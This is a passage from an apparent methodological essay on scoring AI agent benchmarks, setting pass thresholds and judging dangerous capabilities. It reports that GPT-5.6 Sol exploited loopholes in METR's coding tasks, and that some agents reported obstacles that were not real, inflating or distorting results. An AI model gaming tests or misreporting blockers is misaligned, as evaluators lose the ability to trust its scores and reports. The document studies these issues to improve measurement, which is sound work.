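| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.18 | 38.53 | 29 of 70 |

The gate barely lowers o3's score, partly because o3 had few zeros and partly because they were concentrated in the same responses. Each criterion has seven zeros for o3, all from the same seven responses, which would have earned almost nothing without the gate. Claude's 29 responses with zeros had 62 in total, about two each, so they often earned points on other criteria. Claude's overall loss of 11.65 points, spread over those 29 responses, averages about 28 points each. The gate therefore mostly lowered scores that were already poor, and more than half of the 29 would have failed a cut score of 60 without it.

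The agents rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between o3 and Claude grows from 11 to 23 points. A reader who sees only the strict scores might conclude that Claude's typical work is far worse, when much of the difference comes from how often it failed badly on one criterion. Publishing both scores with the number of zeros, as Asthana and colleagues recommend for internal analysis, lets readers see this.

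A strict gate also lets a single mark greatly affect the result. One expert rated each response and a second reviewed the ratings, but the two did not rate independently, so there is no agreement statistic. If experts often differ over whether a response deserves 0 or 1 for data integrity, the strict scores are much less reliable than the relaxed ones.

Asthana and colleagues accepted a response only if it had no zeros, averaged a rating of at least 2.5 and passed at least 80% of its checks. Only 11 of o3's responses qualified, as did nine from each of the other two agents. The three agents are statistically indistinguishable under this rule, although o3 is clearly ahead of Claude on the strict score. A rule that most responses fail leaves few successes to compare, so it can be a good way to decide whether to use a response but a poor way to tell which agent is better.

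### Rescoring the same marks

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) assembled 923,158 results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents. For the three benchmarks that give several marks per task, they scored the same attempts in three ways. They counted the attempts that met every criterion, averaged the share of criteria met, and counted the attempts that met at least half of them.

| Benchmark | Agents | Every criterion met | Average share met | At least half met | Rank correlation |
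|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.28% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

The last column is the Spearman correlation between agents' rankings under the all-pass rule and under the average, where 1 means the same order. HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 criteria per task, so its official all-pass rule is very demanding. On τ²-bench, which averages 1.5 criteria per task, the two rules can differ less.

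HarveyAI-Lab's average of 29.27% does not describe a typical attempt. Krsteski and colleagues report that 30.28% of attempts met at least half of the criteria, and that 8.2% of all attempts met at least 80% but not every one. These figures imply that the attempts that met less than half of the criteria met at most about 17% on average. Many attempts were poor and a sizeable group were good, but nearly all of them count equally as failures under the all-pass rule, which only 0.17% of attempts satisfied.

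The stable rankings are weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, especially for HarveyAI-Lab. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 means that the two orders were identical except for one tie. But the number of records in the corpus implies only about 3,600 attempts on this benchmark, so an all-pass rate of 0.17% is about six successes among all five agents. One lucky success could have changed the all-pass order. The result for TheAgentCompany, with 18 agents and many more successes, is better evidence that agents that meet more criteria also complete more tasks. Krsteski and colleagues also warn against generalizing from so few agents.

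*PaperBenchX*, a set of 93 paper-reproduction tasks, scores an agent on each task with a weighted average and counts the task as fully reproduced if that score exceeds 0.9. GPT-6 Astra had the most full reproductions, with 13. The ten agents' average scores ranged from 27.53% to 59.08%, which could give the impression that the best agent reproduces more than half of the papers. The two measures can separate systems very differently, as five of the agents show.

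| Agent | Average score | Tasks fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 52.52% | 7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.24% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.76% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.47% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.78% | 7 |

GLM-5.3 has a lower average than Qwen3.8-Max but two more full reproductions. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, so the average is the more sensitive measure of overall progress here, but it is a poor measure of whether an agent can fully reproduce a paper. Of 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 exceeded 0.9 overall. The others usually had too little evidence for the paper's result, as Model A did.

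The 0.9 threshold is less strict than an all-pass rule. With equal weights and 38 criteria, the median number, an attempt could miss three and still count as a full reproduction. This allows for a few grader mistakes, but one of the three could be the criterion that tests the main result. Adding a gate on that criterion would prevent an attempt that misses it from counting as a full reproduction.

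### When one task dominates the score

Rankings moved much more in an audit that compared GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks where agents make existing software run faster (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*). The two benchmarks use different aggregation rules. GSO counts a task as a success if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as an expert's version. The score is the share of successes, so each of the 102 tasks is worth just under one percentage point.

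SWE-fficiency measures how close the agent comes to the expert. For each task it divides the agent's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio SR, where 1 means equal speed. It then takes a harmonic mean over N tasks:

score = N / (sum of 1/SR over all tasks), with any SR below 0.001 raised to 0.001

The harmonic mean is the correct average for speeds over equal distances. Someone who drives 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h takes three hours, so the average speed is 40 km/h, not the arithmetic mean of 45. Likewise, if the expert's versions of the programs all took the same time to run, the formula would compare the agent's total running time with the expert's, and one extremely slow program would dominate the agent's total.

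However, SWE-fficiency treats incorrect code as if the agent had changed nothing. If the expert made a program 500 times faster, a failed attempt scores 1/500 and adds 500 to the sum, while a task on which the agent equals the expert adds 1. The limit of 0.001 means that one task can add at most 1,000, which is still more than the other 497 tasks add together if the agent equals the expert on all of them. An agent with those results would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

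Chen and colleagues calculated each task's share of the sum for eight agents. The worst ten tasks, 2% of the benchmark, accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum, depending on the agent. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%.

They then raised the limit from 0.001 to 0.5. Outperforming the expert can reduce a task's contribution by at most 1, so they capped the increase from a bad task at 1 too. Six of the eight agents changed rank.

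| Agent | Official rank | Rank with the limit at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 |

The eight agents form 28 pairs, and eight of those pairs changed order. Chen and colleagues do not propose 0.5 as the right limit, and it has its own drawback, because code that runs at 1% of the expert's speed then counts the same as code that runs at half that speed. But a ranking that depends so heavily on a technical constant is weak evidence about which agent is generally better at optimization.

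The lower limit on sub-claim scores also changes how Models A and B rank. With a limit of 0.001, the harmonic mean of Model A's scores is 0.003, because it scored zero for validation, and Model B's is 0.60. With a limit of 0.5, Model A's mean rises to 0.75, while Model B's stays at 0.60.

Under an all-pass rule, or an average of scores between 0 and 1, one of N tasks can move an agent's result by at most 1/N, so a change of rule has to affect many tasks before it reorders agents of clearly different ability. SWE-fficiency's formula doesn't have this limit, which explains the contrast with *Messier*. The choice of tasks also affects rankings. Under their official rules, GSO and SWE-fficiency rank the same eight agents differently on nine of 28 pairs. They disagree on six pairs when both use GSO's rule and on 11 when both use the harmonic mean.

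### How marking errors accumulate

A grader who makes few mistakes on single criteria can still make many on whole outputs. If a grader recognizes a met criterion 95% of the time and makes mistakes independently, a perfect output has a 0.95ⁿ chance of passing an all-pass rule with n criteria, which is 60% for 10 criteria and 5% for 60. To pass perfect outputs 95% of the time with 60 criteria, the grader would have to recognize 99.9% of met criteria.

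If HarveyAI-Lab's judge were that fallible, the benchmark's 0.17% success rate would be consistent with about 3.7% of attempts being perfect. The judge's real error rate may be lower, but a very low all-pass rate can result from grading errors as well as from agents' mistakes.

Grading errors affect an average much less. A perfect output with 60 criteria would score 0.95 on average, and a rule requiring more than 90% of the criteria to be met would pass it 92% of the time.

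In *Mind2Web 2*, a person and an automated judge marked the same 720 criteria, and an experienced developer examined their disagreements. The judge was wrong on seven criteria (1%) and the person on 27 (about 4%). The average task has 34 criteria. In the worst case, where every error marks a met criterion as failed, a perfect answer would keep its full score about 72% of the time at the judge's error rate, but only 27% at the person's. Checking dozens of details is tiring, so expert marks are not automatically safer for an all-pass rule.

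These calculations assume independent errors, but many errors share a cause. Four of the judge's seven errors occurred because it could not read text inside collapsed sections of web pages, and one such page could affect several criteria. Suppose a grader recognizes every met criterion in 90% of outputs, but only half of them in the remaining 10% because the format is unfamiliar. It still recognizes 95% of met criteria overall. Under each rule, a perfect output now passes with the following probability.

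| Rule, with 60 criteria | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in 10% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 5% | 90% |
| At least 60% of criteria met | nearly 100% | 91% |

Correlated errors therefore make an all-pass rule more dependable, but they make an average less dependable because they no longer cancel out. They can also favour one model over another. If one company's models tend to use the format that causes the judge's errors, those models lose points on every affected output. Krsteski and colleagues cite *CARE*, a study by Zhao and colleagues in which correlated judge errors distorted rankings.

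The direction of the error also depends on the rule. An incompetent output passes an all-pass rule only if the grader misses every one of its failures, which is unlikely if there are several. All-pass errors therefore mostly turn real successes into failures, which is usually the worse mistake on a test for dangerous capabilities.

A second grader can help where the result is close. If a criterion counts as met when either of two independent graders recognizes it, the probability that a perfect output passes all 60 criteria rises from 5% to 86%. The evaluator also needs to check how this rule affects bad outputs, because a failed criterion counts as met if either grader overlooks the failure. If each grader overlooks 10% of failures, 19% of failures will count as met.

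### Repeated attempts

Models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run them several times and have another set of results to combine. They can average the attempts, count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, or count it only if every attempt does. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, then

any success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

every success = pᵏ

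If each attempt has a 0.28 probability of success, the formulas give a 63% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 2% chance of three successes. OpenAI Deep Research, the best system on *Mind2Web 2*, succeeded in 28% of its attempts but solved only 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The 63% figure is too high because the formula assumes that every task is equally hard. The system tended to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and failed every attempt at others.

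The two published figures also limit how many tasks the system can have solved on all three attempts. An average success rate of 28% over three attempts means 0.84 successes per task. If 40% of tasks had at least one success, then between roughly 4% and 22% had three. The same system could therefore score 40%, 28%, or perhaps 10%, depending on whether the evaluator counts tasks solved at least once, averages all attempts, or counts only tasks solved every time.

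The right choice depends on how someone would use the model. A company that will run an agent once per customer, with nobody checking the results, needs to know how often all attempts succeed. For a dangerous capability, whether any attempt succeeds is usually closer to what the rubric claims to measure, because a malicious user can keep trying. But that user also has to recognize which attempt succeeded, so this measure can overstate what a novice gains.

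Counting a task as passed when any attempt succeeds also raises the chance of a false pass. The τ-bench judge that passed 17.3% of failed runs would pass at least one of three failed attempts 43% of the time, if its errors were independent. The more attempts an evaluator allows, the more important it is to check apparent successes by hand.

The evaluator should apply the aggregation rule to each attempt before combining attempts. Suppose Model A met criteria 1 to 7 on its first attempt and only criteria 8 to 10 on its second. Taking the best mark for each criterion would give it ten out of ten, although neither attempt reproduced the experiment. Combining results from different models has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found that at least one of ten agents equalled the expert on 30 of 39 GSO tasks with stable reference results. The best single agent in their comparison did so on 41%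 of the full set. The first figure helps identify tasks that are still unsolved, but no single agent achieved it.

### Invalid runs

Some runs have no straightforward score because the software crashed, the model refused the task or the model broke the rules. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which four succeed honestly, two fail honestly and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With a cut score of 50%, the model fails under the first treatment and passes under the other two.

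Discarding attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, discarding those attempts leaves an easier set of tasks and raises its score. As with a lost log, the evaluator should run the model again after a crash unless the model's own code caused the crash.

*PaperBenchX* counts missing results as zero, and refusals too unless another model can take over. Fable 5 refused 13 of the 93 tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 11, and the system passed those tasks to Opus 5 and used its scores. The published averages for the two Fable models therefore include Opus 5's work. That is reasonable for a customer who would get the same substitute, but it does not measure what Fable itself can do. For a dangerous capability, counting a refusal as zero would be a mistake, because a model that refuses a task may still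 be able to complete it.

The treatment of cheating greatly affected the result when METR (2026), a research organization that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model exploited loopholes so often that METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

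| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives a figure that is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do and puts the horizon far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

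The estimates can still inform some safety decisions despite the wide gap between them. If a decision depended on whether the horizon exceeded 4 hours, even the lowest interval would support a yes. If the threshold were 40 hours, the answer would depend on how the evaluator scored the cheating, and no formula could determine how the model would have performed without it. The evaluator would have to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks.

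## Setting the score that counts as a pass

Models A and B scored 0.70 and 0.60 under a plain average, and both passed because the previous section assumed a cut score of 0.6. With a cut score of 0.65 only Model A would have passed, and with 0.75 neither would. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, an ETS guide for educators and policymakers, that "no purely objective methods exist" for choosing a cut score. Every method depends on someone's judgement of what performance is good enough, but some judgements are much easier to check than others.

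### Where a cut score comes from

| Source | Where the line goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | At the score of a chosen group, such as novices or specialists | The result depends on who was in the group |
| Expert judgement | At the score experts expect from someone barely qualified | Experts have to imagine that person |
| Outcomes | At the score above which the work usually succeeds | Outcome data are scarce |
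| Earlier model | At the score of a model that evaluators already understand | Mistakes about the earlier model carry over |
| Convention | At a round number, or a fixed distance from the average | Nothing connects it to the claim |

Where outcome data exist, they are the best basis for setting the pass score, because they show what a score predicts. *scBench-Long* (2026) tests AI agents on long analyses in single-cell biology. Each run gets a rubric score, and a program separately checks whether the final result is right. Of 1,068 runs, 125 (11.7%) passed the program's check. Among the top tenth of runs by rubric score, 47 of 106 (44%) passed that check, compared with about 8% of the rest. A high rubric score therefore indicates that a run is more likely than average to be right. But a cut score at that level would pass 59 runs with a wrong result and fail 78 with a right one, so it could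 not replace the final check.

An earlier model is a convenient reference point because people have already used it and seen what it can do. Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison when it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities. But the reference model has to stay the same. If each release may score up to 3 points more than the one before it, five releases can add 15 points without any of them exceeding the limit.

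Conventions are common in education too. *Standard setting* describes an examination for 78 medical students in Birmingham with a pass mark one standard deviation below the adjusted average, a choice the researchers call arbitrary. If scores follow a normal distribution, this rule fails about 16% of any group, however good the group is. The 0.9 that counts as a full reproduction in *PaperBenchX* looks like a round-number convention. That is fine for tracking progress, because the threshold stays the same from year to year, but it gives no reason to think that a reproduction becomes good enough to rely on at 0.9.

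### Asking experts item by item

Angoff's method uses expert judgement to set a passing score. According to *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, it was the most popular method for multiple-choice tests by the 1990s. Experts first agree on a description of a borderline performer, someone who only just deserves to pass. Then, for each item, they estimate the probability that this person would get it right.

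Suppose three experts do this for the epidemic rubric. They define the borderline performer as a new doctoral student who can only just be trusted to reproduce a simulation without help.

| Criterion | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four age groups | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 2. Infection rates from the paper | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 3. Schools close on day 20 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 4. Version with schools open | 90% | 85% | 95% |
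| 5. Program finishes | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 6. 100 runs, schools closed | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| 7. 100 runs, schools open | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| 8. Fall of 27% to 33% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 9. Comparison with published figure | 80% | 45% | 75% |
| 10. Variation between runs | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected number met | 8.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Each expert's column adds up to the number of criteria the student would meet on average. The cut score is the mean of these totals, as Ricker explains. Here it is 7.7, so an output must meet eight criteria to pass. Model A met seven and fails, although it would have passed if Expert 2 alone had set the cut score. If the criteria had different weights, each expert would multiply each estimate by its criterion's weight before adding them up.

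The three totals have a standard deviation of 0.8, which Ricker treats as the standard error of the cut score. The usual formula for the standard error of the mean of three independent experts gives 0.8/√3, or 0.46. Even this smaller error leaves doubt about whether the cut score should be seven, eight or nine criteria. Three experts are also too few. Zieky and Perie report that research supports panels of 10 to 15 people meeting for at least two days, so a panel of 13 would need at least 26 working days of expert time.

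The method has two further limits. A borderline performer's average score is close to the pass mark, so such a person would fail roughly half the time. Meeting some criteria can also make up for missing others, so an output can reach a total of eight without meeting criterion 8, which requires the correct result. The experts gave the student only about an even chance of meeting that criterion. An evaluator who regards the correct result as essential still needs a gate.

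Judges in an Angoff panel tend to converge with practice. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a study of nursing examinations, the judges' first estimates had a standard deviation above 20 points on 36 items for one exam, but on only three items for the next. Discussion also changes the cut score very little. *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts* reports cut scores between 62.0% and 65.1% after discussion for the Korean medical licensing examinations of 2017 to 2019, all within 0.8 points of their first-round values.

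Agreement within a panel is limited evidence for a cut score, because another panel may choose a different one. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* compared ratings from nine schools. Four had a cut score of 50%, one had 55% and four had 60%, and their ratings of individual items were only moderately correlated. Some of this variation came from differences in method. For example, one school gave 39 items the same 50% estimate, regardless of their difficulty.

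*Reconsidering the Cut Score* objects more fundamentally that experts have no practical way of knowing how likely a borderline performer is to get a given item right. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that the estimates also depend heavily on how the panel describes that performer. A panel that imagined a postdoctoral researcher would have set a higher passing score for the same epidemic rubric.

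No AI benchmark appears to have a cut score set by an Angoff panel. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* uses AI to help set a pass mark for students, not for AI models. A panel could set a cut score for models in the same way, but the result would be harder to interpret. People who can do the hard parts of a job can usually do the easy parts, so a person's total score is a good guide to what they can do. A model may reach the same total while failing at something that every doctoral student gets right.

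### A line drawn from physicians' answers

Evaluators can base the passing score on how real people do on the test, rather than on how they imagine someone would do. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Hospital physicians wrote answers to 285 randomly chosen cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them with the same rubrics. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the researchers set the passing score at 10.

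A response that meets fewer than 10 criteria earns nothing. From there, credit rises with each further criterion:

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21

| Criteria met | Plain average | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Basing the threshold on real answers is clearly better than choosing a round number, and the researchers avoided circularity by keeping the automated judge out of the calibration. But 10 is the average score for practising physicians, not the score of a barely adequate one. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would earn no credit, which is strange for a minimum standard. The most likely explanation is that physicians don't write down everything they know, and Zheng and colleagues accordingly describe the threshold as a measure of explicit coverage, not as a clinical pass mark.

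They also report that models' scores fall by 19 to 22 points when the threshold replaces the plain average, and take this as a sign that many responses meet some criteria but too few to reach the threshold. But the formula produces a gap of this size even for a model that always reaches the threshold. GPT-5.2 met an average of 52.1% of the criteria, or 15.6 out of 30. If it had met exactly that many in every case, its credit would have been (15.6 − 9) / 21, or about 32%. Its actual credit was 32.9%. The share of responses that meet at least 10 criteria would measure the problem directly.

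The passing score matters more for single responses than for ranking the models. Moving it anywhere from 6 to 16 left the order of the 11 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. But in 2,608 of the 27,500 combinations of model and case, the response met 8 or 9 criteria, so it would have passed with a slightly lower passing score or a slightly more lenient grader.

Physicians graded the physician-written answers that set the pass mark, but GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers, and it is stricter. On a shared set of responses, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. If that ratio held for all responses, one that scored 10 with GPT-5.1 would have scored about 14 with a physician. The models were therefore held to a stricter standard than the physicians were. Having GPT-5.1 rescore the 285 physician answers would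 put both sets of scores on the same scale.

A change of grader can do far more damage than this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM judges with reference scores on essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving examination, using a cut score of 600. The most severe of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After the researchers used 100 essays with known scores to correct for its severity, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified 26%. The correction removed the judge's overall severity but not its errors on individual essays. An evaluator who replaces either the test or the grader therefore has to check the cut score again.

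### Ruling out and ruling in

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a threshold on a test for dangerous capabilities should be reasonably convenient to measure, should correspond strongly to the threat, and should be clear enough that experts who see the results can agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They consider the last property crucial and want any argument about the threshold to happen while people are designing the evaluation.

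Their worked example concerns software developers who work at a power station or similar site and might use an AI system to attack it. The system meets the threshold if, in 10% of attempts, it writes code that spreads through the network and causes damage. This is easy to count and clearly tied to the threat. Whether experts would agree on the result depends on details such as which security products the network runs and how much damage counts.

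A single pass score is rarely enough, because the evidence needed to rule a capability out differs from the evidence needed to rule it in. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting model evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a multiple-choice test on solving problems in laboratory work, on which novices with an undergraduate science background score 60%. The evaluators treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability. They treat a higher score as only some evidence that it has the ability, and as a reason for further testing.

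The asymmetry arises because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to succeed at the bench, but many models that can answer them will fail there too.

Invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose 95% of models with the dangerous ability would score at least 60%, as would 50% of models without it. Suppose also that, before the test, the evaluator thinks the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability.

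- After a score below 60%, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%.
- After a score of 60% or more, it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or 66%.

To rule the ability in, the evaluator needs a threshold that models without the ability rarely reach. If half of the models with the ability scored above 90% but only 5% of the others did, a score above 90% would raise the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 91%. The evaluator could then rule the ability out below 60% and rule it in above 90%. If the test is so easy that models without the ability often get full marks, no threshold can rule the ability in, and the evaluator needs a harder test.

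A low score doesn't always rule out an ability, since a capable model can score badly because it refused to answer or because the evaluators prompted it poorly. McCaslin and colleagues note that reports often leave the reason for a low score unclear. If 30% of capable models fell below the line for these reasons, instead of 5%, a model with a low score would still have a 38% probability of having the ability. A low score is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability only if the evaluators made a serious effort to get a high score.

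### Sampling error at the line

The 60% in the STREAM example is a model's score on a particular set of questions, but the evaluator wants to know its true success rate on tasks of that kind. On 50 independent tasks, a model with a true rate of exactly 60% would score below 60% about 44% of the time. If the evaluator ruled out the ability after every such score, they would miss it in nearly half of the models with that true rate.

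A one-sided test prevents this by asking how low a score has to be before it would be surprising from a model with a true rate of 60%. The probability of k or fewer successes in 50 tasks is

P(X ≤ k) = sum, from i = 0 to k, of C(50, i) × 0.6ⁱ × 0.4⁵⁰⁻ⁱ

where C(50, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of 50. The sum is 3.1% for k = 23 and 5.7% for k = 24. To rule out a true rate of 60% or more at the 5% level, the evaluator therefore needs 23 or fewer successes, a score of 46%. The same calculation in the other direction shows how high a score must be to establish that the true rate is above 60%.

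| Independent tasks | True rate of 60% or more ruled out | Inconclusive | True rate above 60% established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 or fewer (46%) | 24 to 36 | 37 or more (74%) |
| 200 | 108 or fewer (54%) | 109 to 131 | 132 or more (66%) |

The last column concerns only the success rate on the test. The test's difficulty raised the separate question of whether a rate above 60% means that the model is dangerous.

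A small test makes it hard to clear a model that is below the line. A model with a true rate of 50% has only a 34% chance of scoring 23 or less on 50 tasks, but an 89% chance of scoring 108 or less on 200. A developer who wants to show that a model lacks a capability therefore has a good reason to pay for more tasks.

Testing against a low threshold also takes many attempts. Gekker and colleagues set theirs at 10%. Ten straight failures are weak evidence that a model is safe by that standard, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. That probability drops below 5% only after 29 straight failures.

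These numbers assume that the tasks are independent. Running 50 tasks four times each gives 200 results, but much less information than 200 different tasks, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

The human baseline has a sampling error as well. If 20 novices averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average would be 53% to 67%. An evaluator claiming that a model performs below novice level has to allow for both errors, and testing more novices may help more than adding tasks.

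### How often a repeat would give the same verdict

Decision consistency is the probability that two repetitions of an evaluation lead to the same verdict. If a model passes with probability q each time, then

consistency = q² + (1 − q)²

The lowest possible value is 50%, when q is one half. The next table uses a single cut score, with 60% or more counting as a pass. Each repetition uses newly drawn tasks.

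| True success rate | Chance of passing, 50 tasks | Same verdict twice, 50 tasks | Same verdict twice, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 55% | 29% | 59% | 84% |
| 60% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 65% | 81% | 70% | 89% |
| 70% | 95% | 91% | over 99% |

If the pass mark is 60%, quadrupling the number of tasks makes the result much more consistent for a model whose true score is 55% or 65%, but not for one at 60%. A model exactly at the pass mark will pass about half the time however many tasks there are, because any error can push its score either way. Adding tasks only narrows the range of true scores around the pass mark where results are this unreliable. Disagreement between graders, which is also greatest on borderline outputs, makes results near the pass mark even less consistent.

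Average consistency over many models can hide unreliable verdicts near the passing score. If nine out of ten models score far from it, repeating the benchmark will give the same verdict more than 90% of the time, but the tenth model's verdict may be close to random. The useful figure is the consistency at the score of the model being evaluated.

How often the verdict would change also depends on whether the evaluator reruns the same tasks or draws new ones. Suppose a model always solves 31 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 19. It will score 62% and pass every time it runs those tasks. With 50 new tasks of the same kind, it would fail roughly a third of the time. Repeated runs on fixed tasks are therefore good evidence that the model behaves consistently, but poor evidence that the verdict would be the same on different tasks.

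### What each mistake costs

Zieky and Perie distinguish between provisional and operational cut scores. Experts derive the provisional score from the content of the test, and policymakers adopt the operational score after considering whether a false pass or a false failure is worse. Gekker and colleagues write that a test for dangerous capabilities can lead to decisions with serious risks if it misses one. If the test is too strict, they write, it needlessly restricts useful models, and people may stop trusting it by the time a real danger appears.

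Decision theory gives a simple rule for weighing the two. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous capability and F the cost of restricting a harmless model. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, restricting it is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the limit is 10%. In the laboratory example, a score below 60% left a probability of 9%, which is just low enough to release the model. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the limit is 5%, and the same score no longer justifies a release. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, but writing down an assumed value lets others see what the passing score depends on. Two people who agree about the evidence may find that they disagree only about the ratio.

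### Inconclusive results

If a test has only two possible verdicts, the evaluator has to choose one even when the data support neither. Evaluators can avoid this by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", for scores between the two lines. In the STREAM example, every score of 60% or more is in effect inconclusive, because it leads to further testing.

The drawback is that many tests are inconclusive. With 50 tasks and the lines calculated above, a model with a true rate of 50% would get an inconclusive result 66% of the time. With 200 tasks, this falls to 11%.

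The evaluator has to decide in advance what happens if a result is inconclusive. The cautious default is to keep the stronger safeguards until further tests rule out a dangerous capability, and to withhold the pass on a claim about quality. Without such a rule, people under pressure to release a model can treat "inconclusive" as "no problem found".

Adding tasks after an inconclusive result is sensible, but it gives the model a second chance to be wrongly cleared. Suppose the evaluator tests 50 tasks, clears the model if it scores 23 or less, and otherwise continues to 200 tasks and clears it if it scores 108 or less. A model with a true rate of 60% has a 3.1% chance of meeting the first threshold and a 4.9% chance of meeting the second, so the total risk of wrongly clearing it can be as high as 8%. Setting each threshold to allow a 2.5% risk keeps the total within 5%, but this limit doesn't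 hold if the evaluator keeps adding tasks until the score looks right.

### Fixing the line before testing

Someone who already knows that Model A scored 0.70 and Model B scored 0.60 can choose a threshold that passes both, neither or only Model A, and then find a plausible argument for it. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report whether they set their score ranges before or after running the test. In their example, the evaluators registered a 60% threshold with an outside party beforehand.

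*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, froze its grading rubric on 16 July 2026. Any later change requires a new rubric version and a fresh audit of every affected run. An LLM auditor scores each run from 0 to 10, and a fixed rule, rather than the auditor, turns the score into a verdict.

Evaluators can revise a rubric until they freeze it. Before its freeze, *RECLAIM* had a "blocked" verdict for agents that could not obtain something they needed. The researchers reread ten of these verdicts, found that only three of the obstacles were real, and removed the category. Such faults are best found in trial runs. An evaluator who finds one after the runs that count have begun should publish the results under both the old and the new rule.

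A pass threshold also needs a rule for scores that equal it. *PaperBenchX* counts a task as fully reproduced only if the score is above 0.9, so an agent that meets 27 of 30 equally weighted criteria scores exactly 0.9 and does not qualify. The STREAM example is less clear, because its text covers only scores below or above 60%, while the accompanying table groups exactly 60% with the higher scores. A model with a true rate of 60% would land exactly on that threshold, with 30 out of 50, about 11% of the time. Model B's score of 0.60 would likewise pass under a rule of "at least 0.6" but not under "above 0.6".

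Rounding can move a score across the cut score as well. A score of 0.896 passes a cut score of 0.90 if someone rounds it to two decimals first. Computers also store most decimals inexactly, so a program that adds up nine 0.1s typically gets 0.8999999999999999, which fails a rule of "at least 0.9". If the criteria have equal weights, the evaluator can avoid both problems by setting the cut score as a whole number of criteria, such as 27 out of 30.

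## Combining several evaluations into one judgement of dangerous capability

A developer deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold may have a dozen results to consider, from multiple-choice tests to expert ratings. Each has its own scale and cut score. The developer has to combine them into one finding, which helps determine the model's safeguards.

A developer can combine several evaluations into one judgement in three basic ways. It can act as soon as any result crosses its threshold, or only when the tests show every ability that the harmful task requires. Alternatively, experts can weigh all the results and write down a conclusion.

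### Any test or every test

Suppose a developer runs eight tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging it. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one test flags the model is

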